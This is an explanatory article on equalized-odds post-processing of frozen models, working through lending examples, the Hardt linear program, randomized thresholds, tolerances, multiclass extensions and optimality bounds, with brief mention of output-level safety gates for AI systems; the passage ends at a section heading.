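# Equalized-odds post-processing and output-level safety constraints on frozen AI models

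## Background: frozen models, group parity and corrections after training

Post-processing adjusts a trained machine-learning model's outputs with a separate rule and leaves the model itself unchanged. A frozen predictor is a model whose weights no longer change, so only its outputs can be adjusted. In algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, the best-known post-processing rule comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The rule changes a model's decisions so that errors occur at the same rates in every group. Developers of AI systems also correct outputs for safety, for instance with a gate, a component that can block a harmful output before it takes effect.

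### A lending example

A bank has to decide who gets a loan. It knows each applicant's features X, such as income, housing history and household size. It wants to know the outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if the applicant will default. The bank wants parity across groups defined by a protected attribute A, such as race or sex. A model turns the features into a score R, and a higher score means that repayment is more likely. The bank picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score is above it. The decision is Ŷ, which is 1 for an approval.

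Hardt and colleagues worked through this case with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and race as the protected attribute. They counted people as in default if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, 82% of people did not default. Default on an individual new loan was much rarer, at about 2%, and choosing the broader definition for Y made the differences between fairness criteria easier to see.

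Corrections after training can be applied to large language models as well as credit-scoring models. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) posed each case to language models as a multiple-choice question and used the log probability of each answer option as a score. One of their tasks was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They kept the models frozen and applied all their fairness corrections to the output scores.

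### Error rates and the ROC curve

Once the bank knows who repaid, it can count its errors separately for each group a:

- The true positive rate, TPR_a = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of the group's repayers whom the bank approves.
- The false positive rate, FPR_a = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of the group's defaulters whom the bank approves.

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and that 800 of the women and 500 of the men would repay. The bank approves 720 of the women who would repay and 40 of the 200 who would not, which gives women a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2. It approves 300 of the 500 men who would repay and 50 of the 500 who would not, so the rates for men are 0.6 and 0.1. Men who would repay are therefore four times as likely to be refused a loan as women who would repay.

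Moving the threshold changes both rates together. A lower bar lets in more repayers and more defaulters, and a higher bar keeps out more of each. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots all the pairs of rates that a score can reach in this way. For group a, the point at threshold t is

C_a(t) = ( Pr(R > t | Y = 0, A = a), Pr(R > t | Y = 1, A = a) ),

with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the bank refuses everybody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. A score with no information about repayment stays on the diagonal between those corners, and the better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the higher the curve rises above it.

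Each group has its own curve, and in the 2003 data the curve for white borrowers lay above those of the minority groups. Hardt and colleagues caution that a lower curve means the score predicts less well for that group, not that the group defaults more often. They also found that, with a single cutoff of 620, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not.

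### Three kinds of parity

Hardt and colleagues compare three criteria that a bank might adopt. Each requires some rate to be equal across groups. The definitions here use two groups, 0 and 1.

- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The bank approves the same share of women as of men, whoever would repay.
- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). Women and men who would repay have the same chance of a loan.
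- Equalized odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both y = 0 and y = 1. Women and men who would repay have the same chance of a loan, and so do women and men who would default.

In its more general form, equalized odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, explain informally that the prediction gives no further information about an applicant's group to someone who already knows whether the applicant will repay.

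The bank in the example fails all three tests. It approves 76% of the women and 35% of the men, and both error rates differ. Suppose it lowers the threshold for men until it approves 450 of the 500 male repayers, and in doing so also approves 200 of the 500 male defaulters. The true positive rates now match at 0.9, so equal opportunity holds. Equalized odds still fails, because the false positive rate is 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. No other threshold for men can fix this while the women's decisions stay the same, because the women's point lies above the men's curve, where a true positive rate of 0.9 comes with a false positive rate of 0.4. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to use a point that both groups can reach, which the Hardt correction finds.

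Demographic parity pulls in another direction. A bank that could foresee every outcome would approve 80% of the women and 50% of the men, which satisfies equalized odds and violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, along with a flaw that Dwork and colleagues had pointed out earlier: a lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages agree. The two criteria are compatible only in trivial cases when repayment rates differ. If p_a is the share of group a that would repay, the group's approval rate is

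TPR_a · p_a + FPR_a · (1 − p_a).

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. If p_a differs between the groups, their approval rates can be equal only if TPR = FPR, which means the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

Exact equality is rare in a finite sample, so analysts usually report the size of the gap. Xian and colleagues measure the equalized-odds gap as the largest difference between any two groups in any of the rates, which is 0.3 for the bank's original decisions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, treats a demographic parity gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and describes that threshold as a research convention with no legal force. US federal credit law prescribes none of the three criteria and has recently moved further from statistical tests. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial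 Protection Bureau finalised a rule under which it stops using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of unintended bias in lending, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026).

### Why leaving out the protected attribute does not help

Withholding A from the model does not solve the problem, because other features carry the same information. The fairness literature calls this redundant encoding. Woodworth and colleagues list features that could stand in for race or sex in a loan application: education, driving and housing history, the languages an applicant speaks, and the number of people in the household.

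Many features that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal it with high accuracy. If a feature is normally distributed in each of two equally large groups, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the best guess of the group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With n independent features of this kind, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.1·√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is 84% for 100 features and 98% for 400. A model trained on hundreds of features to predict repayment can therefore learn to infer the group whenever the group helps the prediction, even if no column records it.

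Xian and colleagues wanted a method for cases where the decision-maker has no record of the protected attribute A, so they prompted a language model to estimate it with questions such as "Given the income is >$50k, what is the race?" They judge that a reader can easily infer the attribute from the text in two of their datasets, which are made up of biographies and online comments.

Withholding A also has a drawback. Every formula above conditions on A, so a bank that keeps no record of its applicants' groups cannot compute its error rates by group or apply a correction that sets a different threshold for each group.

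### Where a correction can act

Researchers sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training itself, by adding a fairness constraint to the objective or by penalising the model when a second model can recover A from its predictions. Post-processing changes only the model's outputs. Researchers draw the line between the first two stages slightly differently. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, classify the learning of group-neutral representations as pre-processing, while Xian and colleagues classify it as in-processing.

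Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and using their post-processing correction only when that is no longer an option. Many organisations do not have that option because somebody else owns the model. Narla describes vendors that retrain on their own schedule and interfaces that return predictions without showing how the model was developed. Xian and colleagues note that customers of commercial language models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude receive the output text and at best some log probabilities, but cannot access the weights or internal representations.

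Some providers of closed models let customers train a copy further (fine-tuning), but they can withdraw that access. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. When the software company Tessl reviewed the change, cloud platforms still offered managed fine-tuning for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

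Post-processing is also used because it takes less computation. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, one widely used in-processing method took about ten times as long to fit as the same model without a fairness constraint. Post-processing fits only a few thresholds, and one implementation works with any model that produces a score. Retraining a large neural network even once may be impractical. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses post-processing for this reason on systems that detect faked images.

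Rules on revalidation are a weaker reason to avoid retraining a model than they seem. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the relevant text for American banks, is not binding, addresses mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, and the timing and extent of validation depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance lists "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment" as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected, so a bank may add a correction on top of the model instead of building a new one.

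The EU AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains for the leasing industry. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification to a high-risk system, and *Recital 128*, on the same site, extends that idea to any change that may affect compliance with the Act. New approval thresholds for each group could well count as such a change, so a lender should not assume that post-processing avoids a new assessment. These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

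### What stays inside the model

If the bank's model is a neural network, it computes the score from the applicant's features in a series of layers. Each layer before the last turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer combines the final list into the score. The activations are the model's representation of the applicant. In the simplest design, the score is R = σ(w · h(X)), where h(X) is the list of activations just before the output, w is a list of weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

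Activations can differ systematically between demographic groups. Fair-FLIP, a method by Szandala and colleagues that the deepfake paper describes, uses a small set of labelled examples to measure how much each activation in the next-to-last layer varies across groups, then reduces the weight of those that vary most. The paper lists Fair-FLIP as post-processing, but the method changes weights in the final layer, which the customer of a closed model can't access.

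The Hardt correction needs no such access. It produces a derived predictor, a rule that uses only the model's output and A and may randomize some decisions. The rule leaves the activations h(X) unchanged for every applicant. Any auditor who could predict an applicant's race from those activations before the correction can therefore do so equally well afterwards, even when the approvals satisfy equalized odds exactly.

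Hardt and colleagues offered their criterion, which depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". A bank that has equalised its error rates can therefore report a fact about its system's outputs, which raises the question of what that fact establishes about the system itself. The same question arises when the frozen model writes text or runs commands and its outputs must satisfy a safety property, a requirement that some bad event never happens.

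## How the equalized-odds correction is computed

The Hardt correction is the rule with the lowest expected loss among all those that equalise a frozen predictor's error rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues derive it first for models that output only yes or no, and then for models that output a score.

### What the rule may use

The corrected decision Ỹ must come from a derived predictor, so it depends only on the model's output, A and possibly a coin toss. Two women who get the same output from the model therefore have the same chance of a loan, however much their applications differ.

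To set the rule, the bank needs a calibration set of labelled data, separate from the training data, that records each person's outcome, group and model output. For a yes/no model and two groups, the bank only has to count how many people fall into each of the eight combinations of outcome, group and decision. Hardt and colleagues treat the resulting proportions as exact probabilities and ignore sampling error. To apply the rule to a new applicant, the bank needs only the model's output and the applicant's group.

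Some derived predictors satisfy equalized odds but are useless. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant has true and false positive rates of 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues therefore add a loss function ℓ(ŷ, y), the penalty for deciding ŷ when the truth is y, and look for the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalized odds. Under 0-1 loss, every mistake has a loss of 1, so minimizing expected loss maximizes accuracy.

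### The error rates each group can reach

When the model says only yes or no, a derived predictor for group a comes down to two probabilities:

- k_a = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), the chance that the rule keeps a yes.
- f_a = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a), the chance that the rule flips a no into a yes.

Two groups make four probabilities in all, and these describe the rule completely. The coin toss does not depend on the true outcome, so the group's new error rates are

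new FPR_a = k_a · FPR_a + f_a · (1 − FPR_a)

new TPR_a = k_a · TPR_a + f_a · (1 − TPR_a).

Setting each probability to 0 or 1 gives four extreme rules, and each produces one point on the plane of false and true positive rates:

- Refusing everybody (k = 0, f = 0) gives (0, 0).
- Leaving every decision alone (k = 1, f = 0) gives the model's own point, (FPR_a, TPR_a).
- Approving everybody (k = 1, f = 1) gives (1, 1).
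- Reversing every decision (k = 0, f = 1) gives (1 − FPR_a, 1 − TPR_a).

Any other choice of k_a and f_a gives a weighted average of these points, so the rates that a derived predictor can reach for group a fill the parallelogram with these four corners. Because coin tosses add no information about who will repay, no derived predictor can raise a group's true positive rate above the model's own without also approving more of the group's defaulters, unless the model does worse than chance.

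### The linear program

Equalized odds requires both groups to sit at the same point, so that point has to lie in both parallelograms. If p_a is again the share of group a that would repay, the bank chooses k_0, f_0, k_1 and f_1 to minimise

Σ_a Pr(A = a) · [ (1 − p_a) · ℓ(1, 0) · new FPR_a + p_a · ℓ(0, 1) · (1 − new TPR_a) ]

subject to

- new FPR_0 = new FPR_1,
- new TPR_0 = new TPR_1,
- 0 ≤ k_a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ f_a ≤ 1 for both groups.

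The objective and constraints are linear in the four unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. AIF360, an open-source fairness library, takes the true and predicted labels, solves the program and changes predicted labels with the resulting probabilities. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, so with two groups one can also solve it by finding the corners of the overlap between their parallelograms and comparing the losses there. Each additional group adds two probabilities and one parallelogram.

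### A worked example

Suppose a bank's model has false and true positive rates of (0.1, 0.8) in group 0 and (0.2, 0.6) in group 1. The groups are equally large, half the people in each would repay, and the bank uses 0-1 loss. The model is right 85% of the time in group 0, 70% in group 1, and 77.5% overall.

Group 0's parallelogram has corners (0, 0), (0.1, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.2). Group 1's has corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.4). At a false positive rate of 0.2, group 0 can reach a true positive rate of up to 0.82, so the point (0.2, 0.6) lies inside its region. By symmetry, (0.8, 0.4) does too. Group 1's whole region therefore lies inside group 0's, so the overlap is group 1's region.

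With base rates of one half, accuracy is ½ + ½ · (TPR − FPR), so the bank wants the corner where TPR − FPR is largest. The difference is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), −0.4 at (0.8, 0.4) and 0.4 at (0.2, 0.6), so the optimum for both groups is (0.2, 0.6).

Group 1 is already there, so k_1 = 1 and f_1 = 0. For group 0 the bank solves

0.1 · k_0 + 0.9 · f_0 = 0.2

0.8 · k_0 + 0.2 · f_0 = 0.6.

Multiplying the first equation by eight and subtracting the second gives 7 · f_0 = 1, so f_0 = 1/7 and k_0 = 5/7. In group 0, the rule therefore keeps a yes with probability 5/7 and changes a no to a yes with probability 1/7.

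With 700 people in group 0, half of whom would repay, the expected numbers come out whole:

| Group 0 | Model's decisions | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved (of 350) | 280 | 210 |
| Defaulters approved (of 350) | 35 | 70 |
| Correct decisions (of 700) | 595 | 490 |

The rule withdraws 80 loans from people who would have repaid and 10 from people who would have defaulted. It also grants 10 new loans to repayers and 45 to defaulters. Of the 145 decisions it reverses, 125 were right. Group 0's accuracy drops from 85% to 70%, and overall accuracy drops from 77.5% to 70%. Group 1 gains nothing because none of its decisions change. The method equalises error rates here by making one group's decisions worse, which is a serious objection to a bank using it. That objection belongs with the comparison with retraining.

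Sometimes neither region contains the other, as in the lending example from the background section. Women were at (0.2, 0.9) and men at (0.1, 0.6), with 1,000 applicants of each sex, of whom 800 women and 500 men would repay. The two parallelograms cross at about (0.137, 0.616), which is the optimum under 0-1 loss. The bank now has to randomize decisions for both groups. It keeps a yes for a woman with probability 0.68 and changes a no for a man to a yes with probability 0.04. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rate rises from 60% to 61.6% for men and falls from 90% to 61.6% for women. Overall accuracy falls from 81.5% to 70.3%, not far above the 65% the bank would get by approving everyone.

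### From decisions to scores

A yes/no output discards most of the information in the model's score. If the bank also has the score, it can move each group's threshold, which expands the set of reachable true and false positive rates from a parallelogram with one useful corner to the area under an ROC curve.

Thresholds alone are rarely enough, because a single threshold per group puts each group at a point on its own curve, and the rates can match only where the curves meet. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, a 2023 study of this kind of post-processing, shows that if two curves touch only at their endpoints, single thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same decision.

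Randomization fills in the space under each curve. Hardt and colleagues take the convex hull of the curve,

D_a = convhull{ C_a(t) : t ∈ [0, 1] },

which contains every weighted average of points on it. To reach a point in D_a, the bank mixes two thresholds. Suppose that a strict threshold puts men at (0.1, 0.6) and a lower one puts them at (0.4, 0.9), as in the lending example. If the bank uses the lower threshold with probability 1/3 and the strict one otherwise, men end up at (0.2, 0.7). In practice the bank approves every man above both thresholds and refuses every man below both. A man whose score falls between them gets a loan with probability 1/3.

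A common point for all groups has to lie in every hull. When the curves have no dents, the upper edge of the overlap is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate, so the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst sets the limit for everyone. To choose a point γ = (γ_0, γ_1) in the overlap, where γ_0 is the shared false positive rate and γ_1 the shared true positive rate, the bank minimises

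γ_0 · ℓ(1, 0) · Pr(Y = 0) + (1 − γ_1) · ℓ(0, 1) · Pr(Y = 1).

Cruz and Hardt give this form. The original formula by Hardt and colleagues leaves out the two outcome probabilities. This makes no difference if both outcomes are equally common or the losses already account for the probabilities, but otherwise the formula can select the wrong point. Hardt and colleagues find the optimum by ternary search, which repeatedly compares two trial points and discards a third of the remaining range.

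In the lending example, using the score makes the corrected decisions much more accurate. The lower threshold puts men at (0.4, 0.9), which also lies inside the women's region. There, the bank wrongly refuses 130 of the 1,300 repayers and wrongly approves 280 of the 700 defaulters. Its accuracy is 79.5%, compared with 70.3% when it could only flip decisions and 81.5% before any correction. The women's true positive rate stays at 0.9, but their false positive rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

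The available evidence favours a randomized classifier over a deterministic one that approximates equalized odds. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) compared predictors trained for equalized odds and found that, at similar accuracy, the randomized classifier had a much smaller violation than the deterministic one.

### Which randomized rule to pick

Many pairs of thresholds usually lead to the same point, and the choice of pair determines how many people receive a randomized decision. In their credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people between its thresholds. A finite sample gives a curve with gaps, so two thresholds may not reach every point of the hull. *Core concepts*, part of the documentation for Cruz and Hardt's Python package error-parity, describes a rule that mixes at most two thresholds and, if necessary, a decision made entirely at random.

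A newer method, from Jiang and Dobriban (2025), *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first finds the best error rates for each group and then searches for the randomized rule that reaches them while changing the fewest decisions made by a set of group thresholds. In one version, the rule ignores the threshold decision for a member of group a with probability λ_a and instead approves the person with a fixed probability p_a that does not depend on the features. (Here p_a is a setting of the rule, not a repayment rate.) When Jiang and Dobriban imposed four fairness criteria at once, including both halves of equalized odds, the randomization changed about 6% of the threshold decisions in data on criminal reoffending and 3% in data on income.

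Jiang and Dobriban also argue that Hardt and colleagues limited the rates they could reach by treating label flipping and threshold search separately. This is true of the yes/no version, where the threshold is fixed and the reachable rates form only a parallelogram. The criticism is weaker for a score with a continuous ROC curve, because mixing two thresholds can already reach any pair of rates between the curve and the diagonal.

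### Why equal opportunity needs no coin toss

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so the groups' points on the ROC plane only have to lie on the same horizontal line. A continuous curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses every horizontal line between those points, so each group has a threshold that achieves any target true positive rate exactly. The bank then only has to choose the target. Hardt and colleagues show that the loss of the best solution is a convex function of the target, so ternary search works here too.

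The argument depends on continuity. A model that outputs only yes or no has no thresholds to move, and in the two-group example equal opportunity still requires randomization. The lowest-loss solution leaves group 1 at (0.2, 0.6) and keeps a yes in group 0 with probability 3/4, which moves group 0 to (0.075, 0.6). Overall accuracy is 73.1%, compared with 70% under equalized odds, because the bank can use its better information about group 0 to turn away defaulters, which equalized odds forbids. Scores with only a few distinct values cause the same difficulty, and when a curve has a dent, mixing two thresholds can give a lower expected loss than any single threshold.

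### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues used the 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black borrowers, to compare what different rules would cost a lender. They assumed the lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. At that point, the profit from 82 good loans covers the losses on 18 bad ones, so approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would not default.

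They then worked out the most profitable policy under five rules:

| Rule | How the lender sets its cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, approving the same share of non-defaulters in each | 92.8% |
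| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a random decision between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, approving the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, and equalized odds costs it 19.8%. The difference comes from the white borrowers, whose outcomes the score predicts best. Under equal opportunity the lender can still use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters, but equalized odds forces it to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst. The lender is also more cautious under equalized odds, so people in every group who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

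Black non-defaulters are at a disadvantage under a single cutoff and under maximum-profit cutoffs, but at an advantage under demographic parity. For each group, the equal-opportunity cutoff and the average equalized-odds cutoff lie between the maximum-profit and demographic-parity cutoffs.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in equal opportunity because it makes the lender bear more of the cost of poor predictions, which the lender can reduce by predicting better. Without this constraint, a lender that maximises profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group well, and the group's members bear the consequences. Equalized odds gives the lender a stronger incentive to improve, because the cost of predicting badly for a small group is no longer proportional to the group's size.

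The profit figures are for a hypothetical lender with a simple loss function and use the broad definition of default, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages. The differences in profit between the rules depend on how much the groups' ROC curves differ, and a lender with a more accurate score would lose less profit.

### Allowing a tolerance

Exact equality is expensive, and many applications do not need it. Cruz and Hardt relax the requirement so that the groups' rates may differ by up to r. Each group s gets its own point γ^(s) in its own hull D_s, and for every pair of groups a and b

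| γ_0^(a) − γ_0^(b) | ≤ r and | γ_1^(a) − γ_1^(b) | ≤ r.

The loss depends on the overall rates, which are averages of the group rates:

γ_y = Σ_s γ_y^(s) · Pr(A = s | Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Writing the hulls as polygons makes the problem linear again, so a standard solver can handle it. Setting r = 0 gives exact equalized odds. A large enough r removes the constraint and leaves the best thresholds for each group.

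In the two-group example, a tolerance of r = 0.05 lets group 0 move from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.15, 0.65) while group 1 does not change. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%. At r = 0.1 it is 75%. At r = 0.2 the model's original decisions already meet the tolerance, and their accuracy is 77.5%.

A tolerance can also reduce or remove the need for randomization. Under exact equality, every group except the worst-predicted one may have to use a point below its own curve, which requires randomization. A tolerance lets each group's point move back towards its curve. Cruz and Hardt give an example of a score for which r = 0.05 removed the need for any randomization. In the two-group example, group 0 would still need some, because a yes/no model has no other thresholds to use.

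The correction takes little computation. error-parity's *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)* applies it to four groups in income data from the American Community Survey. The solver took less than half a millisecond, and the whole fit took about two seconds. The four true positive rates were 0.70 or 0.65, and the false positive rates were between 0.10 and 0.15. When Cruz and Hardt wrote their paper, popular software packages lacked a relaxed version of the correction, so they released their own. Fairlearn, another widely used package, now lists a tolerance parameter in its threshold tool.

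The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, avoid this by comparing each group's rate with a single central value q, as Jiang and Dobriban also do. This works because the groups' rates differ from one another by at most α exactly when some q lies within α/2 of all of them. The program solves for q along with its other unknowns, so ten groups require 10 comparisons instead of 45.

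### More than two classes

Some models choose among several labels, such as passing an exam at the first attempt, passing at the second, or failing. Equalized odds then covers every kind of mistake. For all groups a and a′ and all classes y and y′, Xian and Zhao require

| Pr(Ỹ = y | A = a, Y = y′) − Pr(Ỹ = y | A = a′, Y = y′) | ≤ α.

Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, extend the original linear program directly. For each group they write three tables of probabilities:

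- Z^a gives the chance of each model output for each true class.
- P^a gives the chance of each corrected label for each model output. It plays the part of k_a and f_a.
- W^a gives the chance of each corrected label for each true class.

The tables satisfy W^a = P^a Z^a, the matrix form of the two equations for the new error rates. Z^a comes from the calibration data, so W^a is linear in the unknown P^a. The requirement that W^a be the same for every group is therefore a linear constraint and can be included in a linear program.

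Putzel and Lee warn that the system has to decide each case by drawing a label at random with the probabilities in P^a, not by picking the most probable label. In the two-group example, a yes in group 0 is more likely than not to stay a yes (5/7), and a no is more likely than not to stay a no (6/7). Always picking the more likely label would therefore restore the model's original decisions and undo the correction.

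Methods that start from scores can use less randomness. Xian and Zhao's algorithm, LinearPost, estimates the risk of error for each class, adds a penalty that depends on the person's estimated group membership, and picks the class with the lowest total. The rule is deterministic apart from a small random perturbation that breaks ties. LinearPost can also work without a record of A by estimating the group from the features, but it is then no longer a derived predictor in the original sense. Xian and colleagues used LinearPost for some of their corrections to frozen language models. They note that Baldini and colleagues had earlier applied the Hardt correction to language models fine-tuned for a task.

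In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep a randomized rule but add a setting that brings it as close to deterministic as the user likes. They acknowledge that always picking the top class may lower accuracy or slightly violate the fairness constraint.

The number of probabilities in the direct extension is the square of the number of classes times the number of groups, so it needs far more data than the yes/no case. Putzel and Lee tested this on four datasets with two groups each. They set the rule on 80% of the data, applied it to the remaining 20%, and repeated this until they had covered every case. Disparity is the average difference between the groups' W tables:

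| Dataset | People | Probabilities | Accuracy before and after | Disparity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 18 | 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 18 | 93% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 18 | 74% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 50 | 78% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

When Putzel and Lee instead set and tested the rule on the same people, disparity fell to zero in all four datasets and accuracy dropped by no more than five percentage points. For people outside the data used to set the rule, the correction reduced disparity only in the largest dataset and increased it in the other three. Most of the damage therefore came from estimating too many probabilities from too few people.

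## What the correction guarantees, and to whom

If the bank knows the joint distribution of A, Y and the model's output, the Hardt correction equalises the groups' error rates exactly, however bad the model is, though a poor model still lowers accuracy. This works because the bank can compute each new error rate from known proportions, and the linear program constrains those rates to be equal across groups.

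The correction equalizes probabilities, so the approval rates of men and women who would repay will still differ by chance in any one month. If each of 100 such men has a 60% chance of a loan, the number who get one has a standard deviation of about five.

Parity carries over to later steps that use only the corrected output. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a score is independent of A given Y, any rule based on that score alone, including any threshold, satisfies equalized odds. A loan officer who reads the full application and overrides some decisions can bring the disparity back, because the application contains further information about A.

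### When a rule needs no coin toss

*Attainability and Optimality* gives the condition under which a deterministic rule f(X, A) satisfies equalized odds. Each decision must occur in every group, and for both outcomes y the sum

Σ_{x : f(x, a) = 1} Pr(X = x | A = a, Y = y)

must be the same for every group a. This is equalized odds written out in terms of features, so it does not tell the bank how to find such a rule. It does show why one is hard to find: the applicants whom the bank approves in each group must make up the right share of the repayers and of the defaulters at once. With randomization, a rule better than chance always exists if the model's output is informative about Y in each group.

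Hardt and colleagues identify a favourable case, which they call matching ROC curves. The groups' curves pass through the same points at different thresholds, so one fixed threshold per group is enough for any loss function.

A bank with a continuous score can also imitate the coin toss. Among the men whose scores fall between two thresholds, it could approve those with an even digit in the sixth decimal place. Lyapunov's theorem on vector measures implies that for each pair of error rates randomization can reach, some deterministic rule reaches the same pair. Randomization is therefore needed mainly for simple thresholds and coarse outputs, although a rule based on the sixth decimal place is as arbitrary as a coin toss.

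### An optimal score gives an optimal rule

The correction ignores everything in the application except the score and A, which seems wasteful. Hardt and colleagues prove that it costs nothing if the score is Bayes optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group:

r*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a].

In that case, some rule derived from the score and A has the lowest expected loss of all rules that satisfy equalized odds, including rules that use the whole application. The result (their Proposition 5.2) holds for any loss function and any "oblivious" criterion, meaning one that depends only on the joint distribution of the decision, A and Y.

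The proof starts with any rule f(X, A) that satisfies the criterion. It then replaces each applicant's application with one drawn at random from people with the same score r and group a, and applies f to that. The decision now depends only on r, a and chance. Because Y is either 0 or 1 and r is the true probability of repayment, the rest of the application adds no information about Y once r and a are known. The swap therefore leaves the joint distribution of decision, A and Y unchanged, so every group's error rates and the expected loss also stay the same. However, the swap can change which individuals get loans.

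Hardt and colleagues warn that the best rule under the constraint may be poor in absolute terms, and may be much worse than the original model. The proof also assumes access to the true probability. A model that outputs only the more likely answer may have discarded information that the correction needs. This possible loss matters when comparing the correction with retraining.

### How close an imperfect score comes

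Woodworth and colleagues note that, for general distributions, nobody can learn the Bayes optimal predictor from a finite sample. Hardt and colleagues therefore bound the loss from using an imperfect score. They measure the difference between two scores R and R′ by the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

d_K(R, R′) = max_{a, y} sup_t | Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(R′ > t | A = a, Y = y) |.

The distance between two scores is the largest difference in their approval rates when both use the same threshold, across all thresholds and all four combinations of group and outcome. If the two scores approve 90% and 87% of the women who would repay at some threshold, the distance is at least 0.03. The distance compares distributions, so two scores can rank individual women quite differently and still have a distance of zero.

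Let R̂ be the model's score and R* the Bayes optimal one. For losses between 0 and 1, some equalized-odds rule Ỹ derived from R̂ and A satisfies

E ℓ(Ỹ, Y) ≤ E ℓ(Y*, Y) + 2√2 · d_K(R̂, R*),

where Y* is the best equalized-odds rule of all. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. A distance of 0.01 limits the excess loss to 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of accuracy under 0-1 loss. At a distance of 0.1 the limit is 28 points, too loose to be useful.

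The constant comes from the geometry of the ROC plane. At the same threshold, each coordinate of a group's point differs by at most d_K between the two scores, so the points are at most √2 · d_K apart. Each group can therefore use the imperfect score to reach a point near the ideal common point. These nearby points may differ between groups, but Hardt and colleagues show that the groups' regions share a point within 2 · d_K of the ideal one. Expected loss changes by at most √2 times the distance moved on the plane, so it changes by at most 2√2 · d_K.

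The bound justifies training a good score and then correcting it. A bank cannot use it to certify a particular model, because computing the distance requires knowing the optimal score. The bound can also be very pessimistic. For example, squaring every score can make the distance large, even though it leaves the ROC curves unchanged and costs the bank nothing.

### What a sample can establish

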